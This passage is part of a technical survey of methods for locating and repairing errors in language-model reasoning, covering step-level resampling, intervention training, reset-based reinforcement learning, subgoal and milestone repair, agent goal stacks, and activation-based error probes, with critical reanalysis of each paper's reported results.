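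The next table shows their results averaged over all eight models and six benchmarks. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes a solution and writes a new one from scratch. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), the model answers questions about individual steps before it rewrites the solution.

| Method without an oracle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary trace | 45.6 |
| Self-Refine | 46.6 |
| CoVe | 46.3 |
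| thought by thought, uncorrected | 52.2 |
| Thought-ICS | 51.5 |
| Thought-ICS with the safeguard | 53.5 |

The safeguard turned a loss of 0.7 points into a gain of 1.3. Self-Refine improved on its own baseline by 1.0 point, so Thought-ICS leads earlier methods almost entirely because it writes solutions differently. The ICML version reports that larger models were better at locating errors but not at deciding whether their answers were right. Instead of prompting the model for that decision, other researchers use signals inside the network to trigger a re-check.

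### Weighting an error by its effect

Even a correctly located error may not be worth repairing. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, express this as a bound on how much local errors can reduce a model's success. They compare the model with an ideal reasoner, called the target. At each step t, they define two quantities:

- eₜ, the local error, is the total variation distance between the target's and the model's probabilities for the next step. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.
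- Sₜ, the sensitivity, is the model's chance of success after the best possible next step minus its chance after the worst.

If ΔJ is the difference between the target's and the model's overall success rates, then

|ΔJ| ≤ Σ E[Sₜ × eₜ]

where E averages over the texts that the target would have written before step t. The proof starts from a known result, the performance difference lemma. It expresses ΔJ as a sum, over steps, of the differences in probability multiplied by the model's chance of success after each choice. Because the differences in probability at each step sum to zero, only the spread of those chances matters.

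Suppose the target always writes 72 in step 2 of the pen trace, while the model writes 72 with probability 0.6 and 74 with probability 0.4. If the model succeeds 95% of the time after 72 and 5% after 74, the local error is 0.4 and the sensitivity is 0.90, so the step contributes 0.36 to the bound. A choice between two ways of introducing the discount might have the same local error but a sensitivity of 0.01, and would contribute only 0.004.

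The bound explains why errors differ in importance, but it is hard to use for finding them. Sensitivity depends on the worst possible next step, however unlikely. The model could write something ruinous at most points in a trace, so a literal calculation would give a high sensitivity almost everywhere. Li and colleagues describe estimating sensitivity directly as intractable and measure the effect of repairs instead. They call a step a "critical reasoning node" if an error there has a large effect on the outcome.

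### One correction at the first error

Their cleanest test uses puzzles in which rules convert one set of resources into another. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to write out a systematic search for a solution. A program can replay every move, so the location of the first error is certain. In about two thirds of first errors, the model applied the right rule but confused a new state with one it had already visited.

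The team took 767 such cases, cut each trace just before the error and had the same model continue it four times. The model succeeded in 16.5% of attempts without help, 44.5% when told only whether the next state was new, and 45.4% when given the whole corrected move. Resampling from just before the error was therefore much less effective than resampling from the same point with one decision supplied. The benefit of correcting the move also depended on how well the model could finish the search. The correction raised success by 22 percentage points for the smallest model and 45 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

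Li and colleagues then studied ordinary reasoning by two recent open models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model made four attempts at 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond and 100 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level problems. Without seeing the reference answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked 3,197 errors in the failed traces and wrote a minimal replacement for each where it could.

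Another OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, audited 48 of these errors. It confirmed 42 (87.5%) as real and judged 33 of their 42 replacements correct. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 75% to 94%, even if the auditor made no mistakes. No people checked the labels, and models from the same company may make the same mistakes. The audit also did not test whether an error was the first, since GPT-6 Astra marked later errors too.

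To find which errors were reproducible, the team turned each error into a separate short question that tested only the faulty operation. An error counted as reproducible if the model that had made it answered wrongly in at least two of four attempts. Only 497 of the 3,197 errors (15.55%) were reproducible. The models could usually perform the same operations correctly in isolation, much as GPT-4 recognized most of its own false claims when shown them separately.

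The team let the models continue from just before each reproducible error, with and without the replacement. They excluded replacements that gave away the final answer.

| Model and benchmark | Errors tested | Success without the replacement | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, GPQA-Diamond | 41 | 17.07% | 41.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPQA-Diamond | 22 | 4.55% | 27.27% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HLE | 272 | 5.15% | 5.88% |
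| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE | 54 | 3.70% | 7.41% |
| All | 389 | 6.17% | 11.05% |

The 6.17% already includes the benefit of cutting before the error and trying again. A replacement added 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 10.6. That is 19 more successes, 15 of them from the 63 errors on GPQA-Diamond. Both models normally answer about 90% of those questions correctly, so they can usually finish once the error is gone. On HLE they answer only 25% and 35% correctly, so they probably run into another difficulty after the error is repaired. Some prefixes may also have contained an earlier error.

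Reproducible errors were not clearly better targets for repair. Replacing the other errors raised success from 5.84% to 9.43%, a gain 1.3 points smaller than for reproducible errors, with a confidence interval for the difference of −2.7 to 6.8. Li and colleagues present the 15.55% as a sign that critical nodes are sparse, but it measures how often a model repeats an error on an isolated question, not how much the error affects the final answer.

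### Training on a corrected step

Having a stronger model write every corrected step is expensive. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead train a model on corrected steps so that it learns to write them unaided. In intervention training (InT), the model receives its own failed trace and a reference solution, compares the two, names the first wrong step and writes a replacement. The same model can do all of this because comparing a trace with a known solution is easier than finding a solution.

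Before training, they tested the replacements on 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed in all of 128 attempts. They sampled 32 continuations from each starting point:

| Text the model continued from | Successful attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| the problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| clean prefix | 0.073% | 31 |
| clean prefix and the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
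| clean prefix and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| clean prefix and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that success rose about twentyfold with the replacement. That ratio is doubtful because the columns are inconsistent. If 31 of 334 problems each had at least one success in 32 attempts, at least 0.29% of all attempts must have succeeded. A more cautious comparison is the number of problems solved, which was 80 with the replacement and 31 from the clean prefix alone.

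On these problems, cutting the trace before the error and resampling worked no better than leaving the error in or starting over. A model that almost never writes the right next step gains little from another chance to write it. Most of the improvement came from the reference solution, so the result does not show that a model can repair such traces by itself. Replacing a step also fixes only that step, whereas other methods give the model a milestone to reach.

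For training, Yang and colleagues collected 1,076 problems for which a replacement step led to at least one success. They fine-tuned the model on the correct steps before the error and the replacement step, but not on the continuation. In a smaller comparison on 235 problems, this version solved 202 at least once, while a version also trained on the continuation solved 111. They suspect that copying complete solutions narrows what the model tries later. After fine-tuning, they trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using rewards for final answers.

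The next table averages scores on four test sets of competition problems. The score is single-attempt accuracy for two of them and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts for the other two.

| Training | Average on the four test sets |
|---|---|
| none | 25.1 |
| reinforcement learning (RL) | 32.0 |
| RL with hints from reference solutions | 29.9 |
| reference solutions, then RL | 21.2 |
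| whole solutions rewritten by the model, then RL | 28.7 |
| InT, then RL | 34.9 |

InT scored about 3 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. The paper highlights a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, from 11.7% to 25.6%, but reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%. The remaining 2 points are less than one of the 40 test problems. The paper's overall average of 33.7 also includes the training problems.

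The comparison with rewritten solutions is more directly relevant to the size of the unit. In both cases the model used a reference solution to correct its own trace, and correcting one step worked better than rewriting the whole solution. Yang and colleagues point out that the text used in InT was the most probable under the original model, since most of it came from that model. Replacements were usually under 200 tokens, in traces that averaged nearly 7,000. The advantage may therefore come as much from keeping the text on-policy as from locating the error.

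### Training on resets

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind Thought-ICS during reinforcement learning. Its method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), requires a way to check final answers but no reference solutions. For each problem, the model writes four solutions from scratch. It then identifies the first wrong thought in a failed solution and writes four continuations from just before that thought. Each continuation receives credit or blame relative to the other three, and the shared prefix receives neither.

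If only one of four continuations from step 1 of the pen trace reached $69.80, training would make that continuation more likely and the other three less likely. It would not penalize step 1, whereas GRPO penalizes every token of a failed trace. It would still penalize a correct statement about shipping in a failed continuation.

A theorem in the paper assumes an oracle that recognizes the points in the model's traces at which some other next step would be clearly better. If p is the share of such points, resetting only at them multiplies the number of samples needed by p² and increases the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor proportional to 1/p. With p at 0.1, that means one-hundredth as many samples and, with the theorem's constants, a guarantee five times as large. In practice, the model guesses where these points are.

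Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo 3 7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. They compared SRPO with ordinary GRPO and with resets to random thoughts, using about eight solutions or continuations per problem for each method. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and six for OLMo 3 7B. The table gives the results for four benchmarks outside mathematics, averaged over three training runs.

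| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Random resets | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, multi-step yes/no questions | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, common sense | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, multi-step yes/no questions | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
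| OLMo 3 7B, common sense | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

For Qwen, random resets account for about two thirds of SRPO's average advantage over GRPO on these four benchmarks, so branching from the middle of a failed trace helped even without locating the error. For OLMo, random resets did worse than GRPO on average, and locating the error seems to have mattered more. The results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points for OLMo's common-sense score with random resets.

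On new problems from the olympiad collection used for training, Qwen scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after SRPO. The gains on other subjects are therefore hard to attribute to better mathematical reasoning. They might partly come from answering more consistently, but the study does not test this separately.

SRPO was also two to three times faster than GRPO and random resets at reaching the same pass rates on programming problems. Training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests, so the result measures how fast the model learned those problems.

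Samanta and colleagues checked the trained OLMo model's resets on these programming problems against error locations chosen by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the prefixes were clean, meaning they did not contain the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of the clean prefixes and 16.3% of the others. A random cut would also leave a clean prefix about half the time if first errors came, on average, midway through the trace. The share of clean prefixes alone therefore does not show that the model located errors better than chance, although the comparison with random resets shows that its choices helped training.

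## Subgoals and milestones as the unit of repair

A model can reach a wrong answer by correctly calculating the wrong thing. Cutting the trace just before its first wrong step can't fix this error, because no individual step is wrong. A subgoal states what a stretch of reasoning is meant to achieve, so a checker can test whether that aim was right and whether the steps achieved it.

### Errors of aim and errors of execution

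The version of the pen trace that also discounts the shipping charge divides into three subgoals:

| Subgoal | Steps | Right aim? | Achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| find the price of the goods | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 × 2 = 72 | yes | yes |
| find the discount on goods and shipping together | 72 + 5 = 77; 10% of 77 is 7.70 | no | yes |
| find the total | 77 − 7.70 = 69.30 | yes | yes, given the discount |

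The total is 50 cents too low only because the second subgoal is wrong, and a check of the arithmetic would miss that.

A step verifier can catch the wrong discount if it compares the step with the problem, but the mistake is easier to overlook in "10% of 77 is 7.70" than in a stated plan to discount the whole order. *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with robots. If a planner specifies a subgoal badly, the robot appears to carry it out correctly but ends up unable to perform the next action. The paper proposes writing down the expected outcome of each subgoal.

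The 74 in the original pen trace is the opposite case, a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-form Planning* (2024) describes similar mistakes in correctly planned solutions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents, which act in software or another environment. It separates dividing a goal badly from taking a wrong action under a sound plan.

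A plan can also omit a subgoal, which leaves no faulty text for a verifier to find. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), seven models planned missions in a simulated world, and all had a precision rate of zero on the 19 missions whose reference plans contained ten or more subgoals. For one mission, a model listed six subgoals but none for opening the doors in its way. The program carrying out the plan inserted 17 more subgoals and still did not complete the mission.

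*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports 822 failed attempts at a goal or subgoal in 119 successful runs by language models on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments. The models recovered from 728 of these failures. In only seven confirmed cases did a model enter a different action from the one it intended, compared with 136 in 144 human runs. Although such slips were rare, a failed attempt did not necessarily have the wrong goal. The counts for models leave out unsuccessful runs, where recovery was probably less common.

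### Scoring subgoals

Some training methods reward a model for each subgoal it achieves. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the researchers define subtasks in advance, and a program extracts a claim for each one from the trace. It compares the claim with a known truth, gives it a score r between 0 and 1, and combines the scores using weights w that add up to 1:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

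*Milestones over Outcome* (2026) applies a similar reward to geometry problems.

Suppose the subtasks in the pen problem are the price of the goods, the discount and the shipping charge, with equal weights. The trace that discounts the shipping would score 2/3, because only its discount is wrong. The trace with the 74 would score 1/3, because both that price and the 7.40 discount calculated from it are wrong. One execution error would therefore lower the score more than a wrong subgoal would, unless the checker calculated the expected discount from the model's own price. This kind of reward also requires someone to know the right subgoals beforehand.

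Hierarchical process reward models score reasoning at more than one level. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) is an early proposal. The reward model in *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) scores each plan and its execution separately. In its training data, a plan or execution is labeled positive if at least one of five rollouts from it reaches the right answer. This rule is lenient, because if the model recovers from a wrong plan in a fifth of its continuations, the plan gets a positive label 67% of the time.

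### Rewriting the bridge to a later milestone

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, use a later step to limit how much a repair rewrites. Their method, Teleological Reasoning Infilling (TRI), works as follows:

1. A model writes a complete trace.
2. A program checks the trace with Python or Lean and finds the first step that fails.
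3. The program scans up to eight later steps for the first one that passes the check by itself. This step is the milestone.
4. A specially trained model writes a bridge from the sound steps to the milestone.
5. The program checks the repaired trace and repeats the process if necessary, up to three times.

The model conditions only on earlier text, so the program reorders the input, putting the milestone after the sound steps and the bridge last.

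Step 4, which gives the shipping charge, would be a useful milestone in the pen trace with the 74. The bridge would then replace steps 2 and 3 with the correct price of 72 and discount of 7.20. But the scan reaches step 3 first, and "The discount is 7.40" passes if the program still uses 74 as the price of the goods. The model would then have to write a bridge from 36 pens to a wrong discount. Any accumulation error can pass this way when its step is checked in isolation. A check of the calculations would also never trigger a repair of the discounted shipping.

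If none of the eight steps passes, TRI falls back on ordinary resampling from the last sound step. This happened in 6.8% of repair attempts on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in that collection), 4.2% on a code-repair benchmark and 11.3% on Lean-Workbook, a collection of formal proofs. The program therefore usually finds a milestone, but these rates don't measure whether the milestone is right. On MATH, the average bridge was 3.2 steps, while the reference solutions averaged 7.3, so a typical repair still rewrote a substantial part of the solution.

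Cheng and colleagues compared TRI with several models that wrote solutions from start to finish, with or without a majority vote. The table gives accuracy on MATH Level 5 for three limits on generated tokens:

| Tokens allowed per problem | TRI | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 10.2 points |
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 41.3% | 8.5 points |
| 4,000 | 53.7% | 47.3% | 6.4 points |

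The paper gives the last difference as 6.9 points, which matches the gap to the second-best alternative. It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Cheng and colleagues state that the solutions in a majority vote had to share about 4,000 tokens, but their main results list 29,472 tokens per problem for a vote among 16 solutions. If the limit applied, each of the 16 solutions had only about 256 tokens.

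Most of TRI's advantage seems to come from training. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 780,000 examples of missing bridges, then on about 312,000 pairs of bridges that had passed or failed verification. The alternatives had no such training. The next table shows how changes to the method affected accuracy on MATH Level 5:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| full method | 53.7% |
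| single pass, without the repair loop | 52.7% |
| supervised training only | 49.8% |
| training pairs judged by GPT-4o instead of the program | 46.2% |
| second passing step as the milestone | 52.4% |
| third passing step as the milestone | 50.8% |

The repair loop added only one point. This may understate the value of bridges. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 1.3 repair calls per problem even for the version without the loop, so the model may still have filled a gap once. A clearer test would have the same trained model resample from the first error with and without the milestone. The fallback cases come close to this, but Cheng and colleagues give their frequency, not their success rate.

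They also report that TRI repaired 73.8% of traces that were initially wrong. If that rate held on Level 5 problems and every repaired trace reached the right answer, accuracy there would be at least 73.8%, but it was 53.7%. Unless they measured repairs on easier problems, many of the repaired traces probably satisfied the verifier but still gave a wrong answer.

### A planner that writes subgoals and an executor that carries them out

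TRI finds its milestones in text that the model has already written. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, instead train a model to state each subgoal before working on it. They argue that a model can lose track of its plan when it plans and executes in one continuous text.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. It found the right number, 2220, early in the trace and confirmed that 30 divides it. It then repeatedly checked whether a smaller number would work, although it had already ruled out the candidates with fewer digits. The main problem was that the model never treated the subgoal as achieved, and judging each step separately would not reveal this.

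The Multi-Level Reasoning (MLR) method alternates between a planner and an executor. The planner writes a short description of the next subgoal and the kind of reasoning it needs. The executor works through the subgoal in detail, and a separate small model summarizes the result for the planner. The planner and executor share one language model, with a small set of extra weights switched on for planning.

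*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that write a whole plan first, and notes that planning doesn't guarantee correctness. MLR chooses each subgoal only after seeing the results so far, so the planner can change course after a problem. But it doesn't locate errors or remove faulty text, so it prevents or works around mistakes more than it repairs them.

To train MLR, the team collected about 80,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and used DeepSeek-V3 to divide them into steps and describe each subgoal. They trained the executor and then the planner on these traces. They followed this with Step-DPO, a version of DPO that compares two candidates at the same point in a trace instead of two complete solutions. Rollouts estimate each candidate's chance g of leading to the right answer, and the team keeps a pair of candidates only if

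ln(g of the better candidate) − ln(g of the worse candidate) > 0.4

The better candidate must therefore be about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the other. In the pen problem, the subgoal of discounting the goods might succeed in six of eight rollouts, and the subgoal of discounting the whole order in one. Their log success rates differ by ln 6, or about 1.8, so the planner would learn to prefer the first subgoal.

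The ablation for Llama 3.1 8B separates the effect of adding a planner from the effect of Step-DPO. The scores are averages over two mathematics benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, and a set of logic problems.

| Model structure | Ordinary DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| one level, without a planner | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| planner and executor | 55.3 | 66.1 |

Adding a planner raised the score by 3.7 points with ordinary DPO and by 7.0 with Step-DPO. For two Qwen models, the gains with Step-DPO were 6.4 and 5.9 points. Training mattered more than the planner, since the planner and executor together scored only 42.2 before either form of DPO.

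The planner's contribution is the best available evidence that subgoals help, but the comparison changes more than the unit of repair. The two-level model learned from subgoal descriptions written by DeepSeek-V3, and Xiong and colleagues collected preference pairs for both the planner and the executor at each sampled step. They report equal data budgets, meaning the same training problems and trajectories. The subgoals also add text when the model solves a problem, although the planner's text is only 10% to 20% as long as the executor's.

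Another ablation used Qwen2.5-1.5B on the two mathematics benchmarks. The one-level model averaged 52.7 and the full method 58.7. The trained executor averaged 55.7 when it had to write both the subgoals and the details. This suggests that about half of the gain does not require a separate planner. The share could be larger, since the executor had not been trained to write subgoals.

Xiong and colleagues also examined faulty traces with help from OpenAI's o1 models, and people confirmed the findings. Planning errors included subgoals that repeated earlier ones, subgoals the model never marked as complete and dead ends it kept pursuing. Execution errors included misapplied rules, unresolved contradictions and known facts the model later ignored. They do not report how common each kind was, so their analysis does not show whether planning or execution errors did more harm.

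### A stack of goals for an agent

An agent often discovers a missing subgoal only when an action fails. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, add an explicit list of goals to ReAct, a common method in which an agent alternates between written reasoning and actions. The list is a stack, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal at the top. A verifier checks the current goal when it becomes active, after a failed action and after an important change in the environment. It answers two questions:

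- Does the current goal contribute to the task?
- Can the agent attempt it now?

If a prerequisite is missing, the program puts it on top of the stack as a new goal. If the current goal doesn't serve the task, the program removes it and returns to the parent goal. After two consecutive failures, another model call classifies the cause as a missing prerequisite, a wrong division of the task, a temporary fault or a dead end. Returning to a parent goal changes only the plan and doesn't undo actions such as sending money.

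In one task, the agent had to settle the cost of a shared dinner through a payment app. Its first attempt to search the contacts failed because it had not logged in. The verifier accepted the current goal but added logging in as a prerequisite, and the agent then passed all ten tests. Ordinary ReAct passed one test, and ReflAct, which has the agent compare its current state with the task before each action, passed four.

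The next table shows success rates on AppWorld (tasks in simulated phone apps), ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). The last two columns show results with one component removed and the stack kept.

| Model and benchmark | ReAct | ReflAct | Full method | Without verifier | Without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld normal | 17.3 | 22.6 | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.5 |
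| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld challenge | 8.6 | 13.2 | 30.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 81.3 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ScienceWorld | 33.2 | 37.0 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o, AppWorld normal | 48.8 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 44.1 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o, AppWorld challenge | 30.2 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 85.1 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o, ScienceWorld | 50.7 | 51.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 48.3 |
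| DeepSeek-V3.2, AppWorld normal | 60.1 | 61.3 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AppWorld challenge | 56.1 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ALFWorld | 84.3 | 86.6 | 94.8 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ScienceWorld | 57.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 62.6 | 69.2 |

The full method had the highest success rate in all twelve rows. Removing the verifier lowered success by 5.3 percentage points on average and made the method worse than ReAct in four rows. Removing diagnosis made it worse than ReAct in seven. A goal stack can therefore lower success if the agent lacks a good way to revise it.

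The largest gains are harder to explain. On the AppWorld challenge tasks, Qwen3.5-9B gained 22 points over ReAct with the full method, and 19 to 20 points when either the verifier or diagnosis was removed. Either component may supply most missing prerequisites, or much of the gain may come from what the two reduced versions share, such as the stack and the extra model calls.

The method uses only prompts and a control program, so none of the improvement comes from training. Extra computation may explain some of it. With Qwen3.5-9B, the method used 2.0 times as many tokens per task as ReAct on the AppWorld challenge tasks and 2.4 times as many on ScienceWorld, but only 6% more on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal token use. Two independent ReAct attempts per AppWorld challenge task would use about as many tokens as the full method and solve about 17% of the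 tasks, well below the full method's 30.7%. On ScienceWorld, two attempts would solve about 55%, more than the full method's 47.4%. These estimates assume that the agent can start again, that an oracle recognizes success, and that all tasks are equally hard. Because some tasks are harder than others, the estimates are too high.

The AppWorld prompts also contain task-specific help. When the verifier checks the whole task, its instructions are to look only for a missing login. ReAct's instructions also explain how to log in, so the verifier's advantage may come from a timely reminder. In the released program, the verifier often outputs only whether the goal is ready and what is missing. The results are therefore stronger evidence about missing subgoals than about wrong ones.

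One of the paper's examples involves a wrong aim. The task was to request $13 from someone, but the agent using ReflAct sent her $13. The agent using the goal stack requested the money correctly after returning to the parent goal, but it returned there because of a diagnosis about a failed search for her account. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their method detected the confusion between requesting and sending money.

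An agent also gets information that a reasoning trace lacks. A payment app returns an error message when the agent has not logged in, but the model gets no such message when it discounts the shipping charge in the pen problem.

### The missing comparison on the same traces

No study appears to have compared subgoals with steps or tokens as units of repair on the same traces. The closest evidence is MLR's comparison of one-level and two-level models, but those models were trained differently and produce different traces. The papers on hierarchical reward models do not test whether scoring plans and executions locates errors better than scoring steps.

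A direct test would use a fixed set of faulty traces and give one model the same token budget for each kind of repair: replacing a token, resampling from the first wrong step, or restating the subgoal and redoing the steps that serve it. The traces should include both errors in choosing a subgoal and errors in carrying it out, since the best unit of repair may differ between them.

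## Signals of error inside the model

When a model incorrectly writes "74" after "36 × 2 =", the text shows only the result of a computation that ran through every layer of the network. Researchers can record this computation and look for signs of an error. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property such as whether a step is correct. Other methods trace which parts of the network produced a token, and some change those parts to prevent the error.

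### A graph of the computation behind each step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which examines how a model arrived at a reasoning step. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a feed-forward block that processes every position separately. The activations inside this block are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A transcoder is a substitute network that learns to give the same output as the block for the same input. It has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time. With so few active, a feature is easier to link to something recognizable, such as multiplication.

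CRV then judges each step as follows:

1. It runs the model on the trace with the transcoders in place of the original blocks.
2. At the last token of the step, it works backwards from the most likely next tokens to the features and earlier tokens that influenced them. The result is an attribution graph, in which arrows show the strength of each influence.
3. It keeps the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence and calculates statistics, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers and how densely they are connected.
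4. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these statistics to predict whether the step is correct.

An attribution graph is different from the dependency graphs in earlier sections, whose arrows connect steps. The pen trace has one dependency graph and five attribution graphs, one for each step.

The team tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems. The next table gives the AUROC as a percentage. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would give 50%.

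| Method | What it uses | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest token probability | output probabilities | 58.81 | 61.87 | 54.91 |
| energy score | raw output scores | 51.08 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| Chain-of-Embedding | changes in activations between layers | 51.03 | 69.39 | 53.57 |
| linear probe | average activations over the step | 52.91 | 54.22 | 55.86 |
| CRV | attribution graph | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |

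The baselines do not include a verifier that judges what a step states, such as a process reward model or a prompted critic. The results therefore show that the computation contains information about errors, but not that CRV finds more errors than such a verifier would. The probes may also be weaker than they could be, since the best linear probe for Boolean and GSM8K problems used layer 0, which represents the words before the network has processed them.

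Only 0.2% of Boolean steps, 1.2% of arithmetic steps and 6.6% of GSM8K steps were wrong, so even a high AUROC leaves many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, CRV had to flag 37% of the correct ones, or about 32 correct steps for every wrong one it caught. To catch the same share on GSM8K, it had to flag 80% of the correct steps, or about 12 for every wrong one. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled the GSM8K steps, so some apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

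Statistics on the graph's connections contributed least to these results. Removing them lowered AUROC on arithmetic from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing the statistics on the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.31.

CRV also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the simple energy score. One trained on GSM8K scored 55.11 on arithmetic and 45.77 on Boolean expressions, the latter worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks gave 65.18 on Boolean expressions, 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K. One classifier can therefore cover several tasks if it is trained on labelled errors from each. The researchers conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the computation.

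### Correcting an answer through one feature

The researchers used CRV to correct two wrong answers. In the first case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph showed that a feature the researchers associated with multiplication was very active in the last layer. They returned to the point just before the error, set this feature to zero and let the model continue. This time the model added 7 first to get 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

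In the second case, the model turned −(5 + (4 × 9)) into −1 − 41 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it write −1 × 41 instead, which gives the correct −41.

The paper presents these cases as evidence that the patterns play a causal role in errors. They show that changing one feature can change the next step, but two selected examples cannot show how often this works. In both cases the researchers knew what the model should have done and chose the feature accordingly. A feature in the last layer also acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so setting it to zero may have done little more than make the model less likely to write "Multiply". Blocking that word would have been a useful comparison.

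A signal that predicts errors may not help correct them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the first reasoning step predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79 (guessing scores 0.5), compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text. When the researchers copied activations from correct traces into wrong ones, the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. They call the signal diagnostic, not causal. But activations from one trace may not fit the context of another, and a smaller change might have worked. The early signal may also partly reflect the problem's difficulty, which would help predict failure before the model has made any mistake.

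### What activations at step boundaries predict

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat a solution as a path through activation space. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to begin each step with the word "Step" and recorded the activations just before each marker and just before the final answer. These recordings show how the model's internal state changes from step to step.

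Correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions differed little at the start but more at the end. Between the first two steps, the average distance moved was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. Between the last step and the answer, it was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

The team then trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Probes on the first two or three steps averaged an AUROC of about 0.63 across layers. Probes on the end of the solution averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 in the best layer. For comparison, the number of steps alone gave 0.65, and features based on output probabilities gave 0.77.

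Sun and colleagues argue that the path of the model's internal states matters as well as the final state, but their results, averaged over three training runs, don't support this. A probe on the state just before the answer scored 0.859 in its best layer, and one that also used the last change in state scored 0.853. They describe the prediction as taking place in the middle of reasoning, but the best version needs the state at the end, after the model has written every step.

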